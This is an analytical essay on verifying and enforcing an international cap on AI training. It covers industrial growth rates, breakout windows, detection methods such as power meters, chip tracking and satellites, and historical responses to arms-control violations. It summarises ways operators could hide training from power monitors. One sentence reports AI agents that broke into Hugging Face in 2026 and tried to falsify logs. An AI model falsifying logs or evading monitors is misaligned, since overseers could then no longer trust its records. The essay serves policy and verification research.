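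Output therefore doubles about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. Robots and chips make up such a small part of total output that even a tenfold increase in their cost hardly changes the doubling time. Growth is this fast mainly because of reinvestment. People now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If an automated economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

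Binder also calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour. The number of robots wouldn't necessarily double in that time, because payback time depends on human wages, while doubling time depends on how quickly the whole chain of mines, power plants and machine shops can reproduce itself.

The yearly doubling applies to an economy that already has the right machines in the right proportions. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects total production to take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again, because power plants need so much capital.

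*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) finds similar delays without assuming that robots build robots. New factories take at least six to nine months in China, and usually 10 to 12. In most Western countries they take two years or more, although American companies have converted car plants in six to 10 months. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, which are gearboxes that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Even if every suitable reducer went into a humanoid robot, the current supply would limit production to about 500,000 robots a year.

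Suppose robots suddenly became good enough to do most manual work at the end of 2027, when the world might be making 200,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think 1.5 to 3 million a year would clearly be achievable by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. Production would have to double every nine to twelve months to reach the first range, and every six to eight months to reach the second. Some industries grew this fast in the Second World War. American output of synthetic rubber grew 4.65-fold a year, doubling every 5.4 months, but it started from almost nothing and took four years to become an industry.

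Two quite different methods give doubling times of around a year, with somewhat faster growth for single products. A yearly doubling is therefore credible for a country that has AI capable of running the factories. Growth could be faster than both estimates if AI also improved the machines, because Binder uses production methods designed for human workers, and Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human managers and engineers run the expansion.

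Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2025) describes three stages in which growth could speed up. AI first directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robot factories then take over and copy themselves about once a year with current technology. Much later, machines that build things atom by atom might copy themselves within days or weeks. The last estimate relies on experience curves (production tends to get cheaper as total output grows) and on the example of organisms that reproduce in days. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling and the limits set by natural resources in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*

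A rough calculation shows how much growth it would take to reach weekly doubling through learning alone. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. Doubling takes about a month after 11 doublings, or 4.6 years, when output is 2,000 times its starting level, and about a week after 18 doublings, when output is 260,000 times its starting level. If energy use grew in proportion to output from today's world total of about 20 terawatts, the economy would by then need 30 times as much energy as all the sunlight reaching Earth. Weekly doubling therefore seems to need either a robot sector that starts out tiny or a radically different kind of machine, such as the atomic-scale devices that Forethought imagines.

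Binder answers several other objections. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it until production had grown twentyfold. Minerals are plentiful, and mining is only about 1% of output, so higher extraction costs would not slow growth much. An economy that avoided fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. Regulation could delay growth, but any country that allowed robots would quickly become richer than those that didn't, so restrictions would be hard to maintain.

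These replies are convincing about the long run, but they matter less for a breakout, because a violator must succeed before the others respond. A four-year delay in electricity supply makes little difference to whether an industrial explosion eventually happens, but it could easily be longer than the time a violator has.

The physicist Mark Gubrud argued in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) that self-replicating machines would make military competition unstable. A country could multiply its arsenal so quickly that even a short head start would matter, which would tempt its rivals to strike first. Inspectors who counted weapons would learn little about how many the country could have a few weeks later. Another physicist, Jürgen Altmann, proposed in *Military Nanotechnology* (2006) that governments agree on limits before anyone deploys such technology.

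The chemist Richard Smalley objected that machines could never place individual atoms precisely enough, and nobody has built a general-purpose atomic assembler since. Binder's scenario doesn't need one, because ordinary robots, mines and factories can reproduce themselves as a group. But inspectors would have much more time with a group that doubles once a year than with the machines Gubrud had in mind.

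### The lead a violator gains before the response

Suppose a violator and its rival have equal industrial capacity. The violator starts growing exponentially while the rival keeps to the cap. When the response takes effect, the violator's capacity compared with its rival's is:

lead = 2^(response time ÷ doubling time)

If the response takes 90 days and capacity doubles every year, the violator ends up with about 1.2 times as much capacity as its rival (2^0.25). If capacity doubles every month, the violator completes three doublings and has eight times as much. If it doubles every week, the violator completes almost 13 doublings and has about 7,400 times as much.

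| Doubling time | Example | Lead after 90 days | Time to a tenfold lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | Electricity early in an automated build-out | 1.04 times | 13 years |
| 1 year | Fully automated economy | 1.2 times | 3.3 years |
| 7 months | Record computing capacity of a single AI data centre since 2024 | 1.3 times | 23 months |
| 5.4 months | American synthetic rubber in the Second World War | 1.5 times | 18 months |
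| 1 month | None so far | 8 times | 3.3 months |
| 1 week | None so far | 7,400 times | 23 days |

Even at the fastest growth rate any large industry has reached, a 90-day response leaves the violator with a modest lead. If capacity doubled every month, the same response would leave an eightfold lead and could be far too late. Responding within 30 days would reduce that lead to twofold.

The last column comes from solving the formula for time:

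time to a lead of M = doubling time × log₂(M)

A tenfold lead takes only 3.3 times as long to build as a twofold one, and a hundredfold lead takes twice as long as a tenfold one. So if enforcers conclude that a violator needs a much larger lead than they first thought, they gain less extra time than they might expect.

The formula can be too pessimistic because it ignores the time needed to open new factories. If they take six months to open, they add nothing to the violator's capacity within a 90-day response time. The calculation therefore has to subtract start-up time from the response time before dividing. This delay offers no protection if the violator already has many automated factories that make permitted goods and can switch to making robots or weapons. Capping robots but not factories would create an industrial version of the compute overhang.

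The violator's starting capacity also matters. A country with 1% of its rivals' capacity would need 6.6 doublings to match them, which would take 6.6 years at one doubling a year and about 46 days at one a week. A country with a fifth of the world's output would equal all others combined after two doublings if they stood still. Small violators are therefore a minor problem for an industrial cap at present speeds, but would become a serious one at weekly doubling.

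If the others respond by growing at the same rate as the violator, a 1.2-fold lead stays 1.2-fold, and the gap in the number of machines continues to widen. Binder gives the example of a two-year head start with production doubling every year, which leaves the leader with four times the production. To remove the lead, the others would have to grow faster than the violator or make it give up capacity.

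### What makes a lead decisive

A lead in industrial output, whether 1.2-fold or eightfold, does not show whether a violator has won. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as one large enough for a project to achieve complete world domination. He expected one project to gain it if AI went from roughly human level to far beyond in hours or days. If the transition took years or decades, he thought several projects would probably stay close together. He observed that leads in past races for strategic technology had usually been between a few months and a few years.

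In enforcing a cap, a violator's lead is decisive once the other parties can no longer stop or reverse it, even if the violator cannot give them orders. This could happen long before the violator is able to dominate the world, for example when it can protect its data centres against any attack the others are willing to make.

A simple model of combat suggests that even small leads can matter in a conventional war. The engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed in 1916 that when every weapon can fire at every enemy weapon, a force's strength grows with the square of its size. If the weapons are equally good, a side with 1.2 times as many destroys the other and keeps 55% of its own, while a side with eight times as many keeps 99%. But these ratios apply to weapons in the field, and three months of slightly higher production would hardly change the balance between countries that have accumulated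 weapons for decades.

Nuclear weapons make the size of an industrial lead less important, because a country that wants to disarm a nuclear rival has to stop nearly every warhead. Suppose the rival can still launch 100 warheads, roughly what one American missile submarine carries. A defence that stops each warhead with 99% probability has only a 37% chance of stopping them all. At 99.9%, the chance rises to 90%, but the country would have to trust that figure without having tested the defence against a real attack of that size.

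To build such a defence, the violator would need large numbers of interceptors or underwater drones, the factories to make them, and time to deploy them. Its rivals would probably see much of this buildup and could threaten to attack before it was ready. For comparison, the United States had a four-year monopoly on nuclear weapons, from 1945 to 1949, and did not use it to gain control over the Soviet Union. It had few bombs at first, and its government did not want to start another war.

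A short lead in AI could still be decisive if the leader did not need factories. AI that was far better at hacking might disable a rival's power grid or data centres and prevent the rival from restarting its own programme. Binder writes that the US government temporarily imposed export controls on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 days after its release because of its hacking abilities, so governments already treat some software as strategically important. With a large compute overhang, a violator might also complete an intelligence explosion in the few months others took to respond.

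A lead of weeks or months could plausibly be enough to stop rival AI projects from catching up with a violator, particularly if the violator can sabotage them. Disarming a nuclear power that quickly seems much less plausible, because the violator would still have to turn any better design into thousands of working machines. Superintelligent AI might find an unforeseen way around this, but a government counting on that would be risking its survival.

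However, the threat of nuclear retaliation also protects the violator, because the others may be unable to bomb its data centres without risking a nuclear war. This makes its lead harder to reverse. A violator might therefore become impossible to stop long before it could dominate anyone. The detection deadline for a cap between nuclear powers should be based on when a violator could no longer be stopped.

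### How the definition changes the agreement

Gan calculates how much depends on the definition of a decisive lead when two countries have equally capable AI and equal compute. No monitoring can deter a breakout that is decisive immediately, so Gan models breakouts that become decisive only after the violator has made a certain amount of progress. Gan measures this as the progress a developer at full speed makes in the first Δ (delta) months after AI can automate machine-learning engineering.

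Research capacity doubles every 12 months in this model, even while both countries pause. If a country starts cheating d months into the pause, the time it needs is:

window = 12 × log₂[1 + (2^(Δ/12) − 1) ÷ 2^(d/12)]

For Δ = 12, a violator that starts on the first day needs 12 months. One that starts after a year has twice the research capacity, so the window shrinks to 12 × log₂(1.5), or about seven months. The agreement is worthwhile as long as the window is at least 6.89 months, the critical window from Gan's main example.

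| Progress that makes a breakout decisive (Δ) | Window at the start | Window after 12 months | Window after 24 months | Last month in which the agreement is worth its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.0 months | 3.3 months | 1.7 months | Never worth it |
| 9 months | 9.0 months | 5.1 months | 2.7 months | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 12.0 months | 7.0 months | 3.9 months | 12.4 |
| 18 months | 18.0 months | 11.2 months | 6.5 months | 22.8 |

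In the last row, a breakout is decisive only once the violator has built AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The same two countries with the same inspectors could therefore have an agreement that lasts almost two years or none at all, depending on how much progress it takes to win. No experiment can settle that amount in advance, and the two governments may disagree about it.

Cheaper monitoring makes a short decisive lead less of an obstacle. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would be 3.45 months, and by the same formula an agreement with a six-month decisive lead would be worth its cost until month 10.9. A slow response ends the agreement sooner. With a 12-month decisive lead and the original monitoring cost, taking two months to decide and act would end the agreement in month 6.9 instead of month 12.4.

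Gan also calculates how far behind a follower must be for an agreement to be worth signing, assuming that the follower learns nothing from the leader and that drawing level counts as decisive. A follower with as much compute as the leader must be at least 11.6 months behind. With half as much, it must be 7.3 months behind, and with a quarter, 4.9 months. Finke puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. In Gan's model, that lead would make an agreement worth signing if the rival had a quarter of the leader's compute, but would be slightly too short if the rival had half. The comparison is loose because Finke's estimate is for today's models, while Gan's figures are for a later period of faster progress.

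The leader can cheat too, but in the main example Gan assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond. If the leader's breakout instead becomes decisive after 12 months of full-speed progress, growing compute shortens the leader's breakout time as well, and the agreement ends in month 12.4 rather than month 18.9. If the leader must reach the final milestone for its breakout to be decisive, that takes long enough that the follower's breakout time still sets the limit, and the agreement still ends in month 18.9.

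If only finishing first is decisive, the follower in Gan's main example gains nothing by breaking out, because the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first. The leader therefore doesn't need to detect the violation in time.

An AI agreement could avoid the dispute over how large a lead is decisive by measuring breakout time up to a visible step, such as a training run above a certain size, much as the Iran deal measured it up to having enough uranium for one bomb. The official breakout time would then be shorter, so the enforcers would need to monitor more or respond faster.

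## How long it takes to detect a violation

The IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, bases its deadlines for detecting missing nuclear material on how long a country would need to turn the material into bomb parts. The same reasoning gives detection deadlines for AI that range from hours to years, depending on how many chips a party holds and how high the cap is.

### The nuclear timeliness goals

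The IAEA calls the time needed to make finished metal parts for a bomb the conversion time. Its estimates assume a well-prepared country, which has already built the secret workshops, tested the process on a substitute material and finished all the non-nuclear parts. According to the 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary, inspectors should detect a diversion within roughly the conversion time. The table sets its goals beside the conversion times in the 2022 edition of the IAEA glossary:

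| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in compounds such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in spent reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals determine how often inspectors visit and can be longer in countries where the agency has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

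In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Cochran (2005) finds it puzzling that the IAEA's detection goal for metal is three to four times the conversion time. He thinks a conversion time of 7–10 days is realistic, because by his estimate Los Alamos took nine days or less to make the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb. He adds that inspections are less frequent than the goals require, because the agency has limited resources and member countries resist more visits.

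Cochran's more serious objection is that even a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to work. It is hardly enough time for the agency's staff to write a report for its Board of Governors, let alone for the Board to go to the UN Security Council. The rule sets the detection time at about the length of the breakout, without subtracting the time needed to decide and act. A late finding can still lead to punishment, and that threat may deter a country that would have one untested bomb and many enemies. The threat would do much less to deter a violator that expects an advantage so decisive that nobody could punish it afterwards.

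A visit every month also doesn't guarantee a finding within a month. If inspectors come at intervals of T, and each visit has a chance p of revealing an ongoing violation, the average detection delay is:

T × (1/p − 1/2)

The IAEA plans its checks of nuclear accounts for either a "high" detection probability of 90% or a "low" one of 20%. With monthly visits, a violation would take an average of 18 days to detect at 90% and four and a half months at 20%. These averages assume that each visit has an independent chance of detecting the violation, so one that inspectors keep missing for the same reason would take longer to find.

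### The same rule applied to AI

For a cap on training, the equivalent of conversion time is how long a site would need to complete a forbidden training run. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second. If it achieves half of that in practice, a site needs the following times:

| H100-equivalents at the site | To reach 10^22 FLOP | To reach 10^24 FLOP | To reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
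| 16 | 15 days | 4 years | 4,000 years |
| 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days | 64 years |
| 10,000 | 34 minutes | 2.3 days | 6.4 years |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 5.6 hours | 7.7 months |

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues forbids runs above 10^24 FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* compares it with three other proposals that specify a limit, one at 10^25 FLOP and two at 10^27. A site with 100,000 chips could break the strictest of these caps in an afternoon, but would need most of a year to break the loosest. Monthly inspections might be enough to enforce the loosest cap but would be useless for the strictest.

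Completing a forbidden run does not in itself give the violator a decisive advantage. Under Forethought's rule and its variations, an intelligence explosion would take about a year with the compute of 2030, but five weeks or less from 2033 on. If the other parties need three months to decide and act, they have nine months to detect a breakout in 2030, but they can't stop one in 2033 or later even if they detect it immediately.

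The IAEA inspects bomb-ready metal more often than natural uranium, and an AI agreement could similarly concentrate monitoring on the sites closest to a breakout. A data centre with 100,000 chips and a nearly dangerous model would need continuous monitoring, while an occasional visit might be enough for a laboratory with a few dozen chips.

### What each kind of monitoring could find, and when

None of the times below comes from enforcing a cap on AI, because no such cap exists.

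| Monitoring | What it observes | Time to a finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meters at declared sites | The rhythm of training in the electricity supply | One to a few days | Simulation |
| Network taps at declared sites | Data passing between chips | Minutes to days | Rough estimate |
| Resident inspectors | Whether machines are present and switched off | Up to 2 weeks for an open violation, 3 months or more for a concealed one | Heinonen's estimates for Iran |
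| Re-running declared work | Whether the results match what the operator declared | 4 days on average, with a 1% sample | Calculation |
| Chip tracking | Chips missing from where they should be | On average, half the time between counts | Calculation |
| Satellite images | New buildings, power equipment and cooling | Months before a large new site opens, possibly never for a small one | Records of known sites |
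| Whistleblowers | Whatever the staff know | Weeks to years | Rough estimate |

The most detailed evidence on detection time is for power meters. When many chips train a model together, they draw high power while calculating and less while exchanging results, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. Chips that serve users have no such regular cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a meter on a data centre's electricity supply and a program that tracks the cycle even when its speed changes. If the operator isn't hiding anything, the program detects at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

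Other governments would not accept a single five-minute alarm as a finding of a violation. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at every honest site. Combining a whole day of data solves most of this problem. Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways an operator might try to hide training. The most effective hid it in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a day the program still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

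With an 87% chance of detection each day, finding a violation takes about half a day on average, if the chance is constant. That is three times as fast as Gan's formula requires to limit a violator to a 1% chance of success in a one-week window. If the chance of detection each day were independent of earlier days, fewer than three runs in a thousand would go undetected for three days. In practice, a run that goes undetected on the first day may well go undetected on the second for the same reason.

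Hiding also slows the violator down. In small-scale training, the method that worked best required 93–267% more compute to reach the same result. With a fixed number of chips, training would take roughly two to four times as long, which would lengthen the breakout.

These results come from simulated electricity data. Other machines whose power use has a similar rhythm could set off the alarm. A meter also can't distinguish permitted training from forbidden training, so it works best at sites that have declared only small training runs or none.

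According to Kimpson and colleagues, a probe around a chip's power cables can distinguish training from other work with 97% accuracy. Counters built into the chips reach 98%, but their accuracy falls to between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases when somebody disguises the work. Inspectors would rarely get such close access, and relying on the built-in counters would mean trusting the operator's hardware. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 tried to falsify logs, which is a good reason to prefer instruments that neither the operator nor its AI controls. The episode doesn't show how quickly inspectors would find a violation, because those agents were under no cap.

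Network taps would record the data that chips exchange. During training, this exchange follows the same one-second cycle as the chips' power draw, so a tap could plausibly reveal training within minutes. The tap has to be inside the data centre, because hardly any of this traffic is visible from outside.

Physical inspection could start soonest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors living on site would shorten the gaps between checks, but they couldn't see what a chip is calculating. It is much easier to see whether a chip is on, so *How to Catch a GPU* recommends switching off any hardware whose use nobody can verify and continuously checking that it stays off. If those chips started drawing power, a simple meter would show it within seconds.

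More advanced monitoring, which would let chips keep working while both sides check what they do, is not ready. Astral Codex Ten says the technology Plan A relies on would take one or two years to prepare. Governments that signed an agreement before it was ready would have to leave many chips idle or accept slower detection.

Inspectors can check declared work by re-running part of it and comparing the results with the operator's records. Suppose a cluster of chips reports its work in hourly pieces, a violator falsifies all of them, and inspectors re-run 1% at random. They have a 1% chance of picking a false piece each hour, so finding one takes 100 hours on average, or about four days. To be 99% sure of finding one, they need 19 days. Re-running 10% would cut the average to ten hours, but the checks would use ten times as much computing. This assumes that inspectors can repeat the work exactly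 enough to recognise a false record.

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because each chip is a separate object that inspectors can count. Plutonium in a reprocessing plant is mostly in liquids and powders, and some always seems to go missing because measurements are imprecise. Cochran puts this discrepancy at 0.5–1% of the plutonium that goes through the plant. For a large plant that handles eight tonnes a year, that is 40–80 kilograms, or five to ten bombs' worth by the IAEA's standard. Cochran concludes that such a plant could lose a bomb's worth about every month without anyone noticing, however often inspectors came.

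Tracking the work chips do is harder than tracking the chips themselves. At a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, a 1% error in measuring computation could leave the work of 1,000 chips undetected, and those chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in 23 days. Once checks are daily, making them more accurate may therefore help more than making them more frequent.

### Why undeclared sites take longer

At a declared site, inspectors know where to put their instruments. To detect a violation at a hidden site, someone must first notice the site, then confirm what it is and convince the other parties, which has taken years in nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, describes how Iraq ran an extensive secret weapons programme, partly near research sites under IAEA safeguards. The programme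 came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War.

Baker found that no state has tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a site under the agency's comprehensive safeguards. Good monitoring at declared sites may have deterred such attempts, but it also gives a determined violator a reason to build elsewhere. Inspectors then depend heavily on intelligence agencies, which have more experience with spying, intercepting signals and watching supply chains.

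A hidden data centre should be easier to find than a hidden enrichment plant of comparable importance. Cochran cites an estimate that a centrifuge plant able to make 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year needs less than 100 kilowatts of power and about 500 square metres. With that much power, a data centre could run only about 100 H100s, which would need more than seven months to perform even 10^24 FLOP.

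Satellites can find much larger sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as an independent check because permits and company statements are not reliable enough on their own. Construction takes months (almost eight for the first stage of Colossus 2), so images can reveal a big new site well before it opens. But an image of a data centre doesn't show what its chips are doing, so it usually justifies an inspection rather than a finding of a violation.

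*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Such sites need large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of their size, while smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings. This limit comes from a single open analysis, whose program recognised every data centre above that size in the sample and missed all four below it. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

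Electricity records could help find sites that satellites miss, if power companies cooperate. But many other customers, such as smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, also draw large, steady loads. *How to Catch a GPU* cites estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Searching for smaller sites therefore means checking many more places with less evidence about each one.

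As the cap on computing falls, the part of enforcement most likely to fail first is detecting hidden capacity. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the smallest size satellites can detect, would need more than six years to break a cap of 10^27 FLOP but only 2.3 days to break a cap of 10^24. *How to Catch a GPU* adds that nobody can rule out sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government actively hides them. The largest of these could reach 10^27 FLOP in under eight months. Inspectors can still monitor known chips and track new ones under a low cap, although they have more sites to cover.

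### Chips without a known location

The other way to find hidden sites is to follow the chips. Public sources show how far outsiders can get:

| | Number of chips | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI chips worldwide | 20.2 million | 100% |
| In data centres that Epoch AI has located | About 3 million | 15% |
| Traced by Epoch AI to the company that owns them | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Not traced to a particular company | 4.5 million | 22% |

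The 15% is low partly because Epoch AI looked only for large facilities that it could verify from public sources. Of the 4.5 million untraced chips, it attributes about 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, investigators could probably trace many of these too, which would leave around a million chips, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for.

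Plan A is more optimistic, estimating that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to most of the others. If that share applied to today's 20.2 million chips, about 300,000 would remain untraced. Starting from Epoch AI's figures, the two governments would have to identify the owners of another 4.2 million chips, then locate nearly all of the 19.9 million to be traced.

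The two estimates are compatible, because governments can demand sales records and search buildings, which Epoch AI can't. But 98.5% is a forecast of how well two rivals would carry out a search that nobody has tried. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges substantial uncertainty about covert projects and says team members had different intuitions about them. If 5% went untraced instead of 1.5%, a hidden project would have more than three times as much compute available and would need less time than the decade or more that Plan A expects.

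The parties can do much of this search before the cap takes effect. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that if they track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, they need to look for hidden stocks only when the agreement begins. Any chips they miss at that stage might turn up within weeks or never.

### Tips from people

Some violations might involve very few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) finds that banned research would be harder to detect than earlier secret weapons work. Chips and data centres are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and research on algorithms needs relatively few of them. The paper therefore recommends anonymous channels for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, and financial intelligence about chip rentals and hiring.

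How quickly a whistleblower comes forward depends on how many people know. If 500 people know about a secret project and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it in any year, there will be one report every two years on average. If better protection and rewards raised each person's chance to one in a hundred, there would be one about every ten weeks. Both probabilities are invented, but even the lower one produces reports more often than the one finding every 31 months that Gan's model requires for deterrence with a 12-month window. The comparison is generous, because other governments may not believe a report until they have confirmed it. A project that used AI systems instead of human researchers would also have fewer people who could report it.

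A weak tip can still shorten the delay by telling inspectors where to look. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which can't refuse. No member has ever used this right, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. An AI agreement could copy the rule, but there are no past inspections of this kind to show how long it would take to get from the first suspicion to an accepted finding.

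### Thresholds that give early warning

The parties can also gain time by forbidding or monitoring activities well before they become dangerous. With a low threshold, a violation starts earlier, so the same detection delay takes up a smaller share of the breakout time. Iran's stockpile limit worked this way because it was about a quarter of the amount needed for one bomb.

*How to Catch a GPU* lists three AI proposals with two training thresholds each. Training needs approval or monitoring above the lower threshold and is forbidden at the upper one, which is 100 times higher in all three proposals. Scher and colleagues set theirs at 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and the other two proposals set theirs at 10^25 and 10^27.

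For one training run at constant speed, the share of the run that remains after it crosses the lower threshold is:

1 − (lower threshold ÷ dangerous level)

A threshold set at a tenth of the dangerous level leaves 90% of the run as warning time, and one set at a hundredth leaves 99%. Lowering the threshold by another factor of ten therefore adds little warning time. The number of chips matters far more. With 100,000 H100-equivalents and a dangerous level of 10^27 FLOP, 99% of the run takes more than seven months. If the dangerous level were 10^24 FLOP, it would take five and a half hours.

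The gap is worth more against a party that is still building up its stock of chips. If that stock doubles at a steady rate, the time from the lower threshold to the dangerous level is:

doubling time × log₂(dangerous level ÷ lower threshold)

With a doubling time of six months, a tenfold gap gives 20 months of warning and a hundredfold gap gives 40. This is a good reason to monitor how many chips a party holds as well as the size of its training runs.

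The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) does both. Owners must register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. An unregistered cluster at that limit would need four years to reach 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the drafters wanted a rule that ordinary people would never break by accident. It also extends registration to any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

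Scher and colleagues give two reasons for setting the training thresholds low. Nobody knows how much computing it takes to produce a dangerous model, and setting the thresholds too high could be disastrous. Algorithms also keep improving, and if their efficiency doubled every year, a hundredfold margin would disappear in less than seven years.

Low thresholds restrict a lot of harmless work. Sixteen H100s running continuously reach 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks, so a university group with a cluster of that size could need approval for a fairly short project. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean giving up some beneficial AI, imposing costs on industry and risking leaks of sensitive information to inspectors.

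Low thresholds also cause more false alarms because they cover more sites. If every data centre above 10 megawatts had a power meter with the 0.1% daily false-alarm rate from Kimpson's simulation, inspectors would get roughly one false alarm every one to three days. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 megawatts would raise that to 10 to 30 a day. These counts include data centres that don't run AI. Each false alarm takes up inspectors' time, and would do far more harm if it automatically shut down a data centre.

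Too many alarms can also slow detection. If 30 arrive each day and inspectors can investigate 20, the backlog reaches 300 after a month, and a new alarm waits 15 days. Inspectors could investigate the largest sites first, because 100,000 chips can do in under six hours what takes 1,000 chips more than three weeks.

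## How long it takes to decide and to act

A confirmed violation has no consequences until somebody acts on it. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made this point in his 1961 article "After Detection—What?", arguing that even near-certain detection will not deter a government that expects to prevent the reaction or tolerate it. Roberts (2001) notes in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* that people usually remember the question as rhetorical, although Iklé tried to answer it.

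A year before the article, Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, distinguished four consequences that a detected violator might face: world opinion could turn against it, or the injured country could respond politically, rearm to the level it would have reached without the agreement, or rearm beyond it. Iklé expected little from world opinion because people forget quickly. He thought economic and political sanctions would impress cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and would probably not work without military measures.

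Rearming only to the old level is a weak threat, because the cheat ends up no worse off than if nobody had signed. Iklé summed up the cheat's view of the bet as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Rearming beyond that level deters better, but the victim must pay for more weapons and accept a greater risk of an arms race.

Deterrence weakens when a response is uncertain. With the payoffs in Gan's model, deterring a cheat takes at least a 32% chance of a timely response. If the victim always responds to cheating it detects, a 32% chance of detection is enough. If the victim responds only half the time, the chance of detection has to be 64%, which takes 2.6 times as much monitoring. If the victim responds less than 32% of the time, even perfect detection does not deter cheating.

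The threat of going back to a race is a deterrent in Gan's main example because each country values a race at only 1.0 and cooperation at 2.5. For a party that valued a race at 2.4, Iklé's objection would apply almost fully, and deterrence would require more than five times as much monitoring.

### What governments did after detection

Three well-known violations show how long the response can take, or whether it comes at all:

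| Violation | When others knew | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| German troops enter the Rhineland, March 1936 | At once | Protests | The troops stayed |
| Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, begun in 1981 or 1982 | July 1983 | Six years of US pressure | The Soviet Union agreed in September 1989 to dismantle it |
| Russian ground-launched cruise missile | US accusation in 2014 | US withdrawal from the treaty in 2019 | Russia kept the missile |

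The Versailles treaty, which Germany had to accept after the First World War, barred German troops from the Rhineland, the region next to France. When Hitler sent them in, the violation was obvious and the stronger French army was close by. But France would act only if Britain joined it, and Britain suggested leaving the matter to the League of Nations. According to *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), historians agree that military action would have succeeded quickly, most likely because the Germans would have withdrawn. There was no detection delay and the execution delay would have been short, but France and Britain never decided to act.

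The Allies had been firmer earlier. In 1920 and 1921 they threatened to occupy German territory, and Germany quickly met most of their demands. In December 1924 their inspectors reported a long list of continuing violations. The Allies nevertheless began to pull their troops out of the Rhineland in January 1926 and disbanded the inspectorate a year later. A month before it closed, a former German head of government described the violations in parliament, with no effect. After Hitler openly renounced the arms limits in 1935, Britain in effect raised the cap by signing an agreement that let Germany build a navy up to 35% as large as the British navy.

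The dispute over the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk ended better. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 banned the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against missiles. Launchers and interceptors could be built in secret and set up fairly quickly, but the large radars needed to guide them took five to seven years each to build. The treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward. The Krasnoyarsk radar was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and the Soviet Union claimed that it was for tracking objects in space.

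The United States raised the radar with the Soviet Union within months of finding it, but took much longer to choose a penalty. President Reagan asked the Defense Department for options in June 1985 and announced his decision in May 1986. It was mostly to continue existing weapons programmes and to stop complying voluntarily with an older arms treaty that the United States had never ratified. None of these measures was specific to the radar. In March 1987 his administration declared that compliance was an essential condition for any future arms agreement, and it signed one nine months later.

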